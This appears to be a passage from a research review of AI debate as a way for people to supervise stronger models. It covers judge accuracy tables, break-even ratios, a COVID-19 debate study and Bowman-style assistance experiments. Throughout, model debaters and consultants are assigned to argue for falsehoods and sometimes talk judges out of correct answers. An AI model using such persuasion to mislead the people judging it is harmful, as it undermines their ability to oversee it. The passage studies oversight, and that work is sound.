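| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main experiment | 41.3% | 35.2% | 10.5% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| People, all three debate groups | 48.5% | 34.7% | 15.9% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 43.3% | 1.2% | 36 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

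GPT-5.2 was by far the best judge in the table. It overturned only two of its 168 right verdicts and corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 overturned its right verdicts at the same rate as the people in the main experiment but corrected its mistakes about half as often as they did. The ratio of its correction rate to its overturn rate was below the 5.8 it needed to break even, so it lost accuracy.

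People would probably also have failed the test that Claude Sonnet 4 failed. Someone who started at 85% accuracy would lose about four points if they changed their mind at the rates in the first row, and about eight at the rates in the second. With Claude Sonnet 4's rates and a starting accuracy of 41.3%, accuracy would rise by about six points. By this estimate, much of the contrast between people and Claude Sonnet 4 comes from their starting accuracy.

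The calculation assumes that the rates stay fixed, which is doubtful. A person who was right 85% of the time would know more about the subject and might be harder to talk out of a right answer. Another reason for caution is that Claude Sonnet 4 did not gain from debate even when a planted belief lowered its starting accuracy to about 50%.

Those planted beliefs give people and models a similar starting point. From there, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about as much as the people who started near 50%. Some model judges therefore did as well as people, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

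Human and model judges differed more clearly when they started with a false belief. People became more accurate after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, as the debate pushed both models further towards the falsehood in their instructions. This may reflect instruction-following more than resistance to persuasion. The people's false beliefs about fusion were their own, whereas the models were prompted to answer from an assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model could interpret these instructions as contradictory.

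The small open models did worst. Without a planted belief, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Only Gemma's loss was significant. Much of the loss came from the order of the speeches. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge that mostly sides with the first speaker can only lose accuracy from a debate where the right side is equally likely to speak first or second.

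### Why people might gain

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their existing beliefs. This fits the human results reasonably well. Most participants had probably never heard of the Joint European Torus, and even an unverifiable sentence about its record gave them something to compare with the rival account. The large models probably had the relevant facts from training.

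The debates may also have made falsehoods unusually easy to spot, because each debater had to stay consistent with its general position. The debater denying that supersonic aircraft existed faced an opponent who could name Concorde and the year it entered service. A debater free to choose its lie could concede that Concorde flew and dispute only a detail of American policy. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

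Even with debate, these people were much less accurate than the weaker models were without it. The five large judge models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything, so a participant who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask one of them than to judge a debate. The experiment still provides evidence about whether people can supervise a stronger model that may be lying.

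### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports another gain for human judges, on a subject many of them already had strong opinions about. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, and the judge could question them between rounds.

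| Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points with debate. With consultancy, mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained five. Each person completed several sessions, so the result is less certain than it would be with 448 independent debates. Someone who judged six debates about the same pandemic may also have learned from the first five.

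The debaters and consultants received reference sources to cite, so this was not a clean shared-input test. Some of the benefit may have come from retrieving evidence, as in the experiments with hidden stories. But access to sources alone was not enough, since the consultants also had them and did not raise accuracy. That is possibly because no opponent could cite what a consultant left out. Measuring what the arguments added would have required a group of judges who read the sources without a debate.

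Consultants often talked judges out of correct answers. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of judges were still right at the end. Consultants who argued for the right answer were more persuasive, changing the minds of 74.7% of the judges who started out wrong. Together, these figures explain why judges could listen to a knowledgeable consultant and be no more accurate on average.

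The break-even calculation for mainstream judges gives a result close to that of the main technology experiment. Debate corrected about 43% of their wrong verdicts and overturned about 13% of their right ones. That is a ratio of 3.2, and they needed 1.8 to break even. At a ratio of 3.2, debate helps judges who start below about 76% accuracy and harms those who start above it. The larger pool of people in the technology experiments had a ratio of 2.2 and would break even at about 69% accuracy.

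Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy result.

### People helped by a single model

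In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer questions from MMLU and QuALITY while chatting with an unreliable language model. The people and the model together were more accurate than either alone. The result was encouraging for human supervision in general, but the study did not test debate, because no opponent challenged what the model wrote.

People may not need to judge the model's arguments to get this result. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-option questions and would guess on the rest, scoring about 65 alone. The model gets 70% right, both on those 30 questions and on the other 70. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 30 + 49 = 79, compared with the model's 70.

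A reanalysis of the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias* suggests that something like this happened on MMLU. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, which would explain part of the pattern, but long cross-examination is still not an obvious source of the success. If people succeeded by filling gaps in the model's knowledge, that strategy will work less well as models come to know nearly everything their users know. This explanation does not cover the gains on QuALITY, where the task was to understand a text.

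The same researchers then ran two studies on topics where people would have little knowledge to add: law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the model's 75%.

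Before the conversation, half of this study's participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers compare this to a one-turn debate. Final accuracy was 73% for this half and 69% for the half without the arguments, and the study found no significant overall benefit. The arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, they multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9 after reading both sides, compared with about 5 without the arguments. They were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, although this was an exploratory result.

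Still, the study measures what two opposing essays add to a free conversation with the model. It has no group that read only the essays, and neither side replied to the other, so it cannot show whether a debate would beat direct answering. Its comparison is harder than in either of the experiments above, because the people without the essays were talking to a model that was usually right, while Carro and colleagues and the COVID-19 researchers compared debate with consultants who were wrong half the time by design.

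The second study involved no debate. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each checked 48 answers by GPT-4, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they found support for one of its claims and took that as support for the conclusion.

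Ten other people did the research without seeing any answer from GPT-4 and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had GPT-4's help. The group is tiny, but its results suggest that a patient person with a search engine would be a demanding baseline for future tests of debate with human judges.
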